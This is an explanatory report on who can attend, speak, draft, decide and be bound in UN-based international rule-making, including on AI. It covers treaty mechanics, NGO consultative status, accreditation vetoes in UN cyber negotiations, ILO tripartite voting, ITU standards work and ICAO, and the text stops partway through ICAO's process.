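# Roles of states, companies and civil society in UN-based international AI rule-making

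## What is a sovereignty-based model of international rule-making?

International rule-making is the process by which governments agree on rules that apply across borders. Much of it happens at the United Nations (UN), where the 193 member states make the decisions. Companies can attend many UN meetings, speak at some and send in proposals, but with very few exceptions they cannot vote. The same is true of civil society, meaning organisations that neither belong to a government nor seek a profit, such as human-rights groups, consumer groups and campaigns.

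Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this arrangement harder to take for granted. A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. This report calls these companies labs. A lab's host states are those whose law and authorities can directly reach the lab, its staff or its data centres. A lab with staff in one country and data centres in another therefore has more than one host state. Most UN members host no labs.

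The UN makes rules under a sovereignty-based model, in which states are formally equal, only states decide, and a state is in principle bound only by rules it has accepted. Diplomats more often call this model "intergovernmental" or "multilateral."

### Equality, consent and non-intervention

The legal basis of this model is the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation. Article 2(1) makes the "sovereign equality" of members its first principle. Article 18 applies that principle by giving every member one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same voting power there as India.

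States consent to the UN Charter's obligations when they join, since Article 4 opens membership to states that accept them. After that, a state takes on new duties mostly through individual treaties, and it can decline to join any of them.

Under the non-intervention rule in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Licensing companies and policing product safety are ordinarily domestic matters, so UN officials could not enter a lab against the wishes of its host state. But the article limits only what the UN may impose, so a host state could still agree by treaty to let inspectors in. The article also makes an exception for enforcement by the Security Council.

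### Treaties, resolutions and Security Council decisions

States ordinarily create binding rules between themselves through treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that sets out how treaties work, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "convention" or a "protocol" may therefore be a treaty, while the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in 2024, is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty.

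A resolution of that kind is normally a recommendation. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly can discuss almost anything but can only recommend measures to members. It does have power over the UN's internal business. It approves the budget, sets each member's share of the costs and creates subsidiary bodies, so it could set up the UN's new AI bodies by resolution in 2025 without states having to ratify a treaty.

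In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), a resolution on digital technology, states "call upon" the private sector to build respect for human rights into new technologies and to provide redress for abuses. Ignoring this call is not in itself illegal. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in which states invited companies and others to contribute and urged firms to comply with law that already applied to them.

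Governments still treat such texts, which lawyers call soft law, as standards and sometimes write them into national legislation. But they don't have to, and Natorski cites the lawyer Annika Knauer's worry that states could opt out of the 2024 resolution by pointing to their own national strategies.

The main exception to case-by-case consent is a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. If the fifteen-member Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order states to impose economic sanctions or cut communications, and it can authorise force if those measures fail. Under Article 25, every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, even if it argued against them or had no seat when the Council made them. A state therefore consents to these decisions only by joining the UN.

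Members of the UN Security Council do not have equal voting power. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it, even if it is aimed at that member. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, therefore both have a veto.

### From an international text to a company

No treaty requires labs to test frontier AI for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If states negotiated one, the Vienna Convention and ordinary constitutional practice would make the steps for bringing it into effect fairly predictable.

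1. **Adoption.** Negotiators settle the wording. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority picks another rule. At this point nobody has to test anything.
2. **Signature.** A government signs, usually subject to ratification. It must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.
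3. **Ratification.** The state formally declares its consent, in many countries after a vote in parliament. It may attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies a clause for that state, provided that the treaty permits this and the reservation does not contradict the treaty's purpose.
4. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect on the terms that its drafters chose, often after a set number of ratifications. From then on each party must perform it in good faith, and none may plead its own national law as an excuse for failing to.
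5. **National law.** Each party passes a statute that requires testing, gives a regulator the job and sets penalties.
6. **The company.** The regulator orders a lab within its reach to test. The lab now has a legal duty.

The duty arises this late because the earlier steps concern only states. The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and defines a "party" as a state that has consented, so a lab cannot ratify a treaty. If a lab skips the tests, other governments can complain about the state that failed to regulate it, but only that state's regulator or courts can act against the lab. In some countries, the constitution makes a ratified treaty part of domestic law without a separate statute, which shortens step 5, but national courts and officials still apply the rule to the company.

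The weak points in this sequence are steps 3 and 5. If the host state never ratifies, the treaty imposes no duty on the lab at home, though other states could still make testing a condition of selling in their markets. If the host state ratifies but passes an inadequate statute, it breaches its obligations to the other parties, but the lab may have done nothing illegal.

A Security Council decision does not require ratification, but it still usually takes effect through national law. Under Article 48 of the United Nations Charter, member states carry out the Council's decisions, so a company normally encounters a sanctions order as a rule of its own government. With soft law, a government can choose whether to write a recommendation into its statutes.

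### Three models and a scale of participation

The sovereignty-based model has two main alternatives. In a tripartite model, governments, employers and workers all vote, as they do at the International Labour Organization. In a multistakeholder model, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, in some versions on an equal footing.

"Multistakeholder" is a slippery word. People apply it to bodies in which companies share in decisions and also to conferences at which companies give speeches and ministers then agree a text among themselves. It is more informative to ask how far each group gets on a scale of participation:

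- **Attend:** be present at the meeting.
- **Speak:** address it.
- **Submit text:** offer wording that the negotiators may use or ignore.
- **Draft:** help to write the text under negotiation.
- **Decide:** vote, or be able to block a consensus.
- **Be bound:** owe a legal duty under the result.

The last item is a burden and does not depend on the others. A state can vote to adopt a treaty but never ratify it, and so not be bound by it. A lab can be bound by rules made at a meeting it did not attend.

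Natorski followed AI negotiations across the UN, the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a club of mostly rich countries) and several regional bodies until mid-2025. Nearly all of them consulted companies and civil society, but states set the agenda, negotiated the final commitments and kept responsibility for carrying them out. At the OECD, outsiders helped with drafting. A group of experts, nominated by governments and to some extent by industry, unions, academics and civil society, wrote an input document for the organisation's AI recommendation, which committees of governments then reworked and adopted. Civil society and companies also took part in the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the states held the most sensitive stage of the negotiation behind closed doors at the request of the United States.

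### A worked text: the Tunis Agenda

The division of roles that diplomats still fall back on comes from an older argument, about who should run the internet. Private companies and technical organisations had built and operated it, and many governments wanted more say. States took the matter up at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The core wording on states' authority was already in the Geneva text, as an extract in a volume from the publisher Tudor Rose shows. States reaffirmed it in paragraph 35 of WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005):

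| Actor | Role under paragraph 35 |
| --- | --- |
| States | Authority over internet-related public policy, as a "sovereign right" |
| Private sector | An important role in developing the internet, in the technical and economic fields |
| Civil society | An important role, "especially at community level" |
| Intergovernmental organisations | Helping to coordinate public policy |
| International organisations | Developing technical standards and related policies |

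Only the states' entry contains the word "authority". Elsewhere in the Tunis Agenda, governments credit the private sector with leading day-to-day operations (paragraph 55) and reserve public policy-making for themselves, "in consultation with all stakeholders" (paragraph 68). They also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, an open meeting for all these groups, and specify that it would have no oversight function and be non-binding (paragraphs 72 to 77).

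The text is less consistent than paragraph 35 suggests. In paragraph 52, states urge international organisations to give all stakeholders the opportunity to "participate in policy decision-making". In paragraph 73, they describe the future forum as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". Each camp can quote the text in support of its position, which probably helped get it adopted.

The negotiation followed the sovereignty-based pattern. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organised the summit, reported in its *Report of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2006) that world leaders agreed the Tunis texts "with the input of" the private sector and civil society. Civil society at least submitted text. In a statement archived by CRIN, a children's-rights network, the groups at the summit said they had got material on public financing into paragraph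 21 of the Tunis Agenda. That paragraph is a single sentence on the crucial role of public finance in serving rural areas and disadvantaged populations, and the claim of authorship is the groups' own. On the last item of the scale, nobody is legally bound, because the Tunis Agenda is a summit declaration, not a treaty.

States have not moved far from it since. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the Tunis Agenda, the value of multi-stakeholder cooperation and the sovereign equality of states in three consecutive paragraphs. Supporters of the multistakeholder model were content with this outcome. CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that one coalition called it a positive signal.

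The Tunis division of roles depends on telling operations apart from public policy. This is manageable for much of the internet's technical infrastructure but harder for frontier AI, where a lab's decision to release a model with uncertain dangers is an operational choice and arguably also a matter of public policy.

### The argument over who should decide

The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, made the main case for the sovereignty-based model during talks on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that states annexed to the Pact for the Future. In the submission that Natorski quotes, the coalition wrote that the compact "must be a States-led process" with full and equal participation of all states, especially developing countries, and that other stakeholders needed to observe national laws. One reason for this model is that only states can legislate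 and punish, so a rule meant to bind a lab must eventually go through a government. Another is the standing it gives to poorer countries. A country with no lab and little money has one vote in the General Assembly, and it might have nothing comparable in a forum that gives seats to those with expertise or market share.

Another argument for the sovereignty-based model is accountability. A government that breaks a treaty answers to the treaty's other parties, and a democratic government also answers to its voters for signing it. A company's directors answer mainly to its owners, and an NGO's directors to its members or donors.

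How well the case for a sovereignty-based model holds in practice depends on the country. A small mission has an equal vote but may lack the staff to follow every negotiation, and Natorski notes that states' diplomatic capacities differ. States can also cite sovereignty as a reason to have fewer international rules of any kind. When UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, negotiated its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, Russia and Iran were among the states that resisted on sovereignty grounds, and they were opposing other governments more than companies or NGOs.

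The main objection is that governments do not represent everyone whom the rules affect. A person whose government ignores or persecutes her has no one else to represent her in a body of states. After the Assembly's 2024 AI resolution, the digital-rights organisation Access Now and several allied groups wrote in a joint statement that the resolution's approach to governance "does not reflect a true multistakeholder model". The complaint about participation is old. About a month after the Tunis summit, WSIS Civil Society wrote in *Much more could have been achieved* that it could have contributed more if it had been able to participate more fully.

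The objection also concerns private power. Natorski cites Marietje Schaake and Ian Bremmer, who argue that large technology companies now weaken even powerful states and shape the global order themselves. If they are right, rules that states write alone may not reach the people who control the technology. But someone who fears these companies' power could as easily want to strengthen states against them as to give them a vote. The Group of 77's demand that companies obey national law fits the first view.

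Natorski finds that states keep the decisive role, but this finding covers only the formal stages of rule-making. It would not account for a lab persuading its host government before the talks open, and Natorski lists such indirect influence among the questions that need further research.

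## How do companies and NGOs get into a UN negotiation, and what may they do there?

States decide which companies and NGOs may enter a UN negotiation. An NGO can get in with consultative status, a standing accreditation that lets it attend and address meetings of certain UN bodies but not vote. NGOs and companies can also apply to join one particular negotiation, if the states running it accept outside applicants. Failing that, a friendly government can put one of their people on its delegation. A single hostile government can often block an application to one negotiation, but it has much less power over an NGO that already holds consultative status.

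### Consultative status

Under Article 71 of the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 elected states, "may make suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs. The word "may" means that ECOSOC decides, so no NGO has a right to status. The article also covers only ECOSOC's own work. SUNS (1996), a news service on development negotiations, pointed out that the Charter makes no provision for NGOs anywhere else in the UN. That July, ECOSOC (1996) recommended that the General Assembly examine NGO participation in all areas of UN work, but states still decide access to the Assembly's negotiations separately for each process.

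The rules in force are in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as resolution 1996/31. They create three categories of NGO:

| Category | Who qualifies | Attend | Speak | Submit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Large organisations with members in many countries, active across most of ECOSOC's fields | Public meetings of ECOSOC and its commissions | To ECOSOC if the NGO committee recommends it; to commissions that consult it | Statements of up to 2,000 words; may also propose agenda items |
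| Special | Organisations known for their competence in a few of those fields | The same meetings | To commissions that consult it; to ECOSOC only on subjects that no subsidiary body covers | Up to 500 words to ECOSOC, 1,500 to commissions |
| Roster | Organisations that can make occasional useful contributions | Meetings in their own field | To commissions, at their request and on the Secretary-General's recommendation | By invitation, at the same lengths as special status |

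Here, the UN circulates written statements to governments as comments, which governments do not have to take up as they would amendments. The UN Charter also places NGOs below the other non-voting participants, because it lets states without a seat on the Council take part in its deliberations but provides only for consultation with NGOs.

Consultative status also helps NGOs outside ECOSOC. When the UN convenes an international conference, states "as a rule" accredit NGOs that have this status, while other NGOs must first show that their work is relevant. Under paragraph 50, active participation is welcome but "does not entail a negotiating role".

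The Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, made up of 19 states, examines each application and makes a recommendation to ECOSOC. An applicant must have existed for at least two years and must apply by 1 June to have its case heard the following year. If the applicant is a national organisation, the committee also consults its home government, and the applicant may respond to the government's comments.

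Deferral is a bigger risk for applicants than refusal. Any committee member can question an applicant, and the case can then be delayed to a later session. According to ECOSOC's *Rapport du Comité chargé des organisations non gouvernementales*, the committee had 651 applications before it at a session in August and September 2021, including 387 left over from earlier sessions. It recommended status for 264 organisations, deferred 320 and closed the files of 65 that had not answered its questions.

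It is hard to tell whether a delegate is questioning an organisation to get information or to cause delay. Two questions from 2022, reported in a United Nations meeting summary, may have been asked for either reason. Israel's delegate asked Òmnium Cultural, a Spanish organisation, for a detailed list of its activities over two years, and Greece's delegate asked a Turkish federation of Islamic civil-society groups what it meant by work on "social status".

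States can also take status away. NGOs in general or special status must report on their activities every four years, and ECOSOC can suspend an organisation for up to three years or expel it. Grounds include receiving money from international crime and making no useful contribution to the UN's work for three years. The most contentious ground is a pattern of acts contrary to the Charter, including "unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts" against member states. The committee must give written reasons and let the NGO reply, and an expelled NGO can reapply after three years. But the committee is made up of governments, so governments judge whether an NGO's criticism of governments is abuse.

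### Why a trade association can qualify and a company cannot

Resolution 1996/31 does not explicitly ban companies, but its requirements in paragraphs 10 to 13 are an obstacle for them. An applicant needs a democratically adopted constitution, a representative body that sets its policy, and members who control it by voting or similar means. Most of its money should come from those members. The resolution's basic definition of an NGO, any organisation not established by a government or intergovernmental agreement, would on its own cover most firms.

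A company does not meet these tests, because its shareholders vote as owners, usually in proportion to their capital, and its money comes from sales and investment. A trade association meets them easily, because its member companies pay dues, choose its leadership and authorise it to speak for them. Its members can all be for-profit businesses, since the tests concern how the association itself works. For example, a draft decision before ECOSOC (1996) listed the Union of Arab Banks alongside Médecins du monde for general consultative status.

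A few business bodies have even better access. The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide federation of businesses, is an observer at the General Assembly. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) lists it as a speaker in that capacity at a UN cybersecurity meeting.

A lab therefore cannot hold consultative status, but it can join an association that does. But the association speaks for competitors who may disagree about regulation, so its statements will tend towards what they can all accept. A lab could also fund a non-profit organisation to apply in its place. That organisation would have to wait two years, disclose its donors and explain to the committee why its money did not come from members. A lab can speak in its own name only in a negotiation that accepts companies.

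### Applying to one negotiation

For each UN negotiation outside ECOSOC, states adopt rules called modalities, including rules on who may attend, speak and submit text. Many of these negotiations use a no-objection procedure. The secretariat sends the list of applicants to all member states, and each applicant gets in unless a state objects.

A no-objection procedure is harsher on applicants than the procedure for conferences in resolution 1996/31. Under the resolution, states can comment on an applicant, the applicant can answer, and the preparatory committee decides. If the committee has not decided within 24 hours of taking up the secretariat's recommendation, the applicant gets interim accreditation. Delay therefore helps the applicant, whereas it helps the objector under a no-objection procedure.

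Two UN negotiations on cyber issues treated some of the same applicants very differently. One was the Open-Ended Working Group of 2021–2025, in which all UN members could discuss the security of information technology and how states should behave in cyberspace. After months of argument, states agreed in April 2022 on its modalities, the rules for outside participation, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, published. NGOs with consultative status only had to tell the secretariat that they wanted to take part. All other applicants went through a no-objection procedure, in which a single state's objection could exclude them, as SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* reported.

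States blocked 32 of the 86 organisations that applied by this route. According to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*, these included Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (a coalition of technology companies) and the CyberPeace Institute (an NGO). The CyberPeace Institute protested that this was not the "judicious" use of the veto that states had promised. The other 54 joined 17 organisations that Digital Watch counts as holding consultative status, for a total of 71.

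The best account of who objected comes from Alexandra Paulus of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a rejected applicant, who told SC Media that Russia and Ukraine were responsible for most of the vetoes. Russia probably accounted for the larger share, since Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7* describes the Russia-based groups that Ukraine objected to as a small number of the total. Ukraine did explain its objections, saying that those groups had a relationship with the Russian government.

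Organisations that got in could attend formal meetings, speak at a session set aside for them and send papers for the working group's website.

The other negotiation took place in the committee that wrote the UN Cybercrime Convention. When the General Assembly set the committee's procedure in May 2021, the United Kingdom proposed an amendment on admitting outside groups, and states passed it by recorded vote, according to a UN meeting report. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, reports that under the amendment an objection counted only if the committee as a whole agreed with it. A state that wanted to keep Microsoft out would therefore have needed other states' support.

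The committee had to settle its list of organisations in February 2022. According to a United Nations document, Costa Rica proposed including every organisation that had applied, presumably because the Chair's draft had left some out. Within a week, Human Rights Watch (2022) told the committee that all the NGOs that applied had been able to register.

Companies also got in. Digital Watch (2024) lists Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord among the participants at the committee's final session. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2023) had earlier thanked the committee for a "robust and inclusive process", while noting that it had no consultative status.

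Their rights were modest. The UN drugs and crime office (UNODC) served as the committee's secretariat. Its *Information for multi-stakeholders* limited written submissions to 2,000 words, and UNODC posted them online. The General Assembly had also encouraged the Chair to consult outside groups between sessions. For one set of meetings in New York, UNODC offered one place per organisation, first come, first served. Organisations without a designated seat had to share one microphone position, behind a nameplate reading "Stakeholder".

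The different rules may explain the difference in admissions, but two cases can't prove it, and the timing also differed. The committee met to settle its list on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States vetted the working group's applicants months into the war, when Russia and Ukraine each had more reason to exclude organisations from the other side.

Organisations admitted to a treaty negotiation are not guaranteed a place in the meetings that later oversee the treaty. The General Assembly adopted the Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and more than 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. States then had to write rules for the oversight meetings. In January 2026, a clause that would preserve access for organisations accredited to the negotiation was still in brackets,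 meaning that states had not agreed on it (Global Partners Digital, 2026). The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime later described a deadlock in Vienna, with some states still opposing outside participation.

### What replaced the working group

The Global Mechanism, the permanent body that succeeded the working group, held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its modalities, which UNODA has published, begin with a commitment to engage outsiders in a "systematic, sustained, and substantive manner". They also keep the no-objection procedure, with some additions:

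1. An objecting state must tell the Chair that it objects. It can choose whether to say why.
2. The Chair passes on any information to all member states and holds informal consultations for up to three months.
3. If there is consensus, the Chair can propose that states confirm the applicant anyway.
4. If there is none, the applicant stays out while the Chair keeps talking.

The third step requires consensus, including from the state that objected, so it works only if that state backs down. Canada and Chile had proposed a majority vote as a last resort, and 41 states supported the proposal, according to interface, a think tank. The final rules did not include it.

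In the procedure's first year, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Russia alone objected to 43, including think tanks, universities and cybersecurity companies. Objecting states almost never gave a reason, and the blocked organisations had no formal appeal. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose that they both work for blocked organisations.

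Other counts differ. A speaker at the July session put the number of objections at more than 60, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). NAIIS (2026), a Russian association whose application succeeded, gives a total of 70 NGO applicants, citing the secretariat, which may be a narrower count than the 92. On any of these figures, states blocked a larger share than the 37 per cent they had kept out of the working group.

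Successful applicants keep their accreditation for the rest of a five-year cycle. They can attend plenary sessions and review conferences, speak in a dedicated session and, if time allows and the Chair agrees, speak after states. States told them to keep their contributions "apolitical". At the July session, 14 accredited organisations asked to speak and got four minutes each. One was the Italian cybersecurity firm IMQ Intuity, so individual companies can be accredited.

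Blocked applicants can still send in papers. They can also attend the Mechanism's informal thematic groups, where objections do not apply, according to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). The signatories, including Microsoft and the Tech Accord, argue that input matters far less once states have negotiated the outcome. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether access changes outcomes at all.

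### A place on a national delegation

An engineer from a lab or a lawyer from an NGO who joins a national delegation can enter meetings that are closed to observers. Governments choose their own delegates, so other states are not given a list of names to object to. Hakmeh and Kaspar urge sympathetic governments to open their delegations to organisations that other states have shut out.

Company or NGO representatives who join a government's delegation give up some independence, because they work under the government's instructions and, if they speak, speak for the country. This suits a lab whose interests match those of its host state, but it is not much use to an NGO whose main complaint is about its own government.

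### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum, which grew out of the Tunis summit, has no comparable barrier. Companies, NGOs, officials and individual engineers can all register, and they speak on the same panels. A company that Russia kept out of the Global Mechanism can take part without Russia's permission. But the Forum adopts no binding text, and it is probably this open because states have little to gain from excluding people from a meeting that cannot bind them.

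The December 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society kept this arrangement. In the review's outcome document, the UN General Assembly called the Forum the primary multi-stakeholder "platform for discussion" of internet governance, made it permanent after two decades of temporary mandates, and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it.

The Assembly also tried to connect the Forum more closely with the rest of the UN. The Forum's organisers are to report its results to UN bodies, which are supposed to take them into account. They are also to develop a dialogue among governments in which all other groups can participate. These measures do not include any power to make decisions. States adopted the document by consensus, although several delegations registered reservations, according to Digital Watch.

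### One negotiation, three applicants

Suppose the General Assembly opens talks on an agreement about testing frontier AI and copies the Global Mechanism's modalities. Those modalities formally set no precedent, but states reused much of the working group's system when they wrote them. Three organisations want to take part: a Californian lab, a Brussels trade association that includes the lab and has held special consultative status for years, and a Nairobi NGO with four staff, founded eighteen months ago.

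| Applicant | Route | Where states can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | Applies in its own name | Any one state can object |
| Trade association | Tells the secretariat that it will attend | In the NGO committee, by deferring its original application or later recommending that it lose its status |
| Small NGO | Applies in its own name, being too young for consultative status | Any one state can object, including Kenya |

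If one government objects to both the lab and the NGO without giving a reason, and holds firm through three months of consultations by the Chair, the talks open without them. The trade association still takes its seat, because the government had no chance to veto it.

The lab can no longer speak for itself, but it can brief the association's speaker. It can also ask the US government for a place on its delegation, or make its case to the officials who are going. The NGO can ask an accredited organisation to present its views. The Discover MUN Foundation did this for a coalition of youth groups at the Global Mechanism in July 2026, using its four minutes to speak on their behalf. Both the lab and the NGO can send papers and attend any informal groups.

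Under the cybercrime committee's rule, the objecting government would have needed the committee's agreement for its objection to stand, and the lab and the NGO would probably both have got in. The NGO would then have had to get someone from Nairobi to New York for each session, and the committee's secretariat had no money for organisations' travel.

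## Which international bodies give companies or civil society more, or less, than an observer's role?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the only UN agency in which employers and workers vote on treaties alongside governments. At the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, companies help write technical standards. The aviation, nuclear and chemical-weapons bodies depend on companies for expertise or access to their plants. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, by contrast, governments have promised to protect their policies from the industry's influence.

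### Employers and workers vote at the ILO

The ILO has 187 member states, according to its *Conference Guide* (2025). Each can send four voting delegates to the annual conference in Geneva: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives every delegate an individual vote, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government. Governments nominate all four, but they must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. If a government names an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer delegate may speak but not vote.

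If all 748 delegates voted, a treaty would need two thirds of the votes, or 499, to pass. Neither the governments' 374 votes nor the combined 374 of employers and workers would be enough. The employers' 187 votes could not defeat a treaty that everyone else supported. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* (La Hovary, 2015) explains the same 2:1:1 ratio of governments, employers and workers on the ILO's board as a way to stop employers or workers from outvoting governments.

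That board, the 56-member Governing Body, sets the conference's agenda. Governments, unions and employers' organisations can suggest topics. The ILO's secretariat then sends governments a questionnaire, which they answer after consulting employers and workers in their own countries. A committee of all three groups drafts the text, usually over two annual conferences. The committee weights its votes so that each group has equal strength, which gives employers and workers more say over the wording than over final adoption. Technical experts can join a committee but cannot vote.

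A treaty also needs a quorum. The votes for and against must add up to at least half of the delegates attending and entitled to vote, and abstentions do not count. In June 2005 a treaty on work in fishing failed because of this rule. *A Lost Opportunity*, Mathew's account for a fishworkers' organisation, gives the result as 288 votes for and 8 against, a total one short of the quorum. Employers from rich and poor countries had abstained, and so had many Asian governments, including China, India and Indonesia.

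Brightmine's *ILO Conference debates global employment issues* reports 139 abstentions. If that count is right, the treaty would have passed had between one and 136 abstainers voted against it instead, because their votes would have completed the quorum and still left at least two thirds in favour. The employers needed the governments that joined them to block the treaty, and the delay lasted only two years. In 2007 the conference adopted a fishing treaty by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, according to Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007).

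The ILO has since used the same procedure to regulate automated management. In June 2026 its conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that platforms must disclose automated decision-making and provide for human review. *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in the Indian communist party newspaper People's Democracy, reports that a year earlier the employers and the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and India had opposed a binding convention and lost a recorded vote.

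Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a final vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Adoption required 276 of the 414 votes cast. China and Japan now voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. The American delegate said his government did not support a prescriptive, binding convention in fast-evolving areas of the economy.

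Employers seem to have gained something from the drafting despite losing the earlier vote. The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's continued ability to determine employment status under its own law. But a platform company has no seat of its own at the ILO and must work through its national employers' organisation. Human-rights groups such as Human Rights Watch have no vote.

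Only states that ratify an ILO convention have duties under it. National Law Review considers American ratification unlikely, but an American platform would still have to obey the law of any ratifying country where it does business. Unions and employers' associations keep a role after ratification, because either can tell the ILO that a state is failing to observe the convention. The Governing Body can publish the complaint if the government gives no satisfactory answer. A complaint from a single conference delegate can also lead to a commission of inquiry.

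States agreed to this in 1919 largely because they feared revolution. The Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia, strikes were spreading across Europe, and La Hovary cites historians who describe the ILO as an "insurance against revolution". Governments thought workers would not accept a merely consultative role. An American union leader, Samuel Gompers, chaired the commission that designed the organisation. States also had a commercial motive. According to the preamble of the ILO's constitution, a country with inhumane working conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs, and 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, attributes Britain's interest above all to its position as a leading industrial nation.

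The tripartite model has been hard to extend beyond its original groups. The ILO's first director tried to give cooperatives a formal role in the 1920s, and La Hovary records that he and several successors failed to bring in wider civil society. She also describes a crisis that began in 2012, when employers and workers disagreed over whether ILO law includes a right to strike. Trade unions had members, elected leaders and the power to stop work, a combination few other parts of civil society have had. This made it fairly clear in 1919 who could speak for labour and what governments would risk by refusing it a role.

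### Companies help to write standards at the ITU

Companies can join the ITU as Sector Members. The amended constitution published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 2017) describes the ITU as an intergovernmental organisation in which "Member States and Sector Members" cooperate. Sector Members are mostly companies, and they join one or more of the ITU's three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. In 2011 the ITU had 192 Member States, 536 Sector Members and 145 Associates, which have narrower rights (ITU, *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union*, 2011).

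Companies and NGOs can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as Sector Members, which can provide chairs for meetings, propose work and take part in adopting technical recommendations. Article 3 of the ITU's constitution sets out members' rights and duties. A company needs its own state's approval to join and pays tens of thousands of Swiss francs a year. The ITU can waive the fee for some international organisations, but the cost and the technical workload favour companies over NGOs.

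Drafting happens in study groups, where a telecoms engineer can submit text and defend it against a rival firm's proposal. Once a group thinks a draft is mature, the ITU normally circulates it for four weeks. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes an ITU recommendation without a vote. The ITU and two other standards bodies jointly developed the video-compression standard H.264 in this way. Nobody has to follow a recommendation unless national law or a contract requires it, but if a firm ignores one, its equipment may not work with anyone else's.

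Recommendations with regulatory or policy implications take a slower route. The ITU first consults Member States, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. No Member State at the meeting may then oppose the text. This procedure applies the Tunis Agenda's distinction between technical work and public policy, but there can still be disagreement about which route a draft should take.

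Only states can make treaties. ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?* explains that only Member States can vote, that conferences reach almost all decisions by consensus and that each country must ratify the result. States cannot vote if they are behind on their payments or have not joined the ITU's basic treaties, which was the case for 17 of the 193 members when the undated explanation was written. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty, while dozens of others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, refused. Companies had no vote, but the American delegation included people from industry and civil society.

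Governments created the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because telegraph messages had to pass between incompatible national systems. Private companies owned many of the undersea cables, and in the early 1870s states began admitting these companies to conferences as non-voting participants. States needed the companies' engineers and gave up little by letting them write standards that nobody had to adopt.

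### A state can opt out of an aviation standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a dispute over commercial aviation. In late 1944, more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for air travel after the war. The United States, which led the world in aircraft production, wanted airlines to fly freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The negotiators left most of that dispute to later deals between pairs of countries, but their technical committees agreed on matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting Chicago Convention created ICAO, which began work in 1947.

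ICAO's standards sit in 19 annexes to the convention. Together with its non-binding recommended practices, they number more than 12,000, and ICAO says that a new one typically takes about two years:

1. **Proposal.** Member states and ICAO's own committees and panels can propose a change. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists accident investigations among the sources of new work.
2. **Drafting.** Specialist panels and working groups, which generally include experts from both governments and industry, prepare the text.
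3. **Review.** The Air Navigation Commission examines most drafts, and states and international organisations send comments. ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* describes a body of 19 people whom states nominate and ICAO's Council appoints. They are supposed to act independently of their governments.
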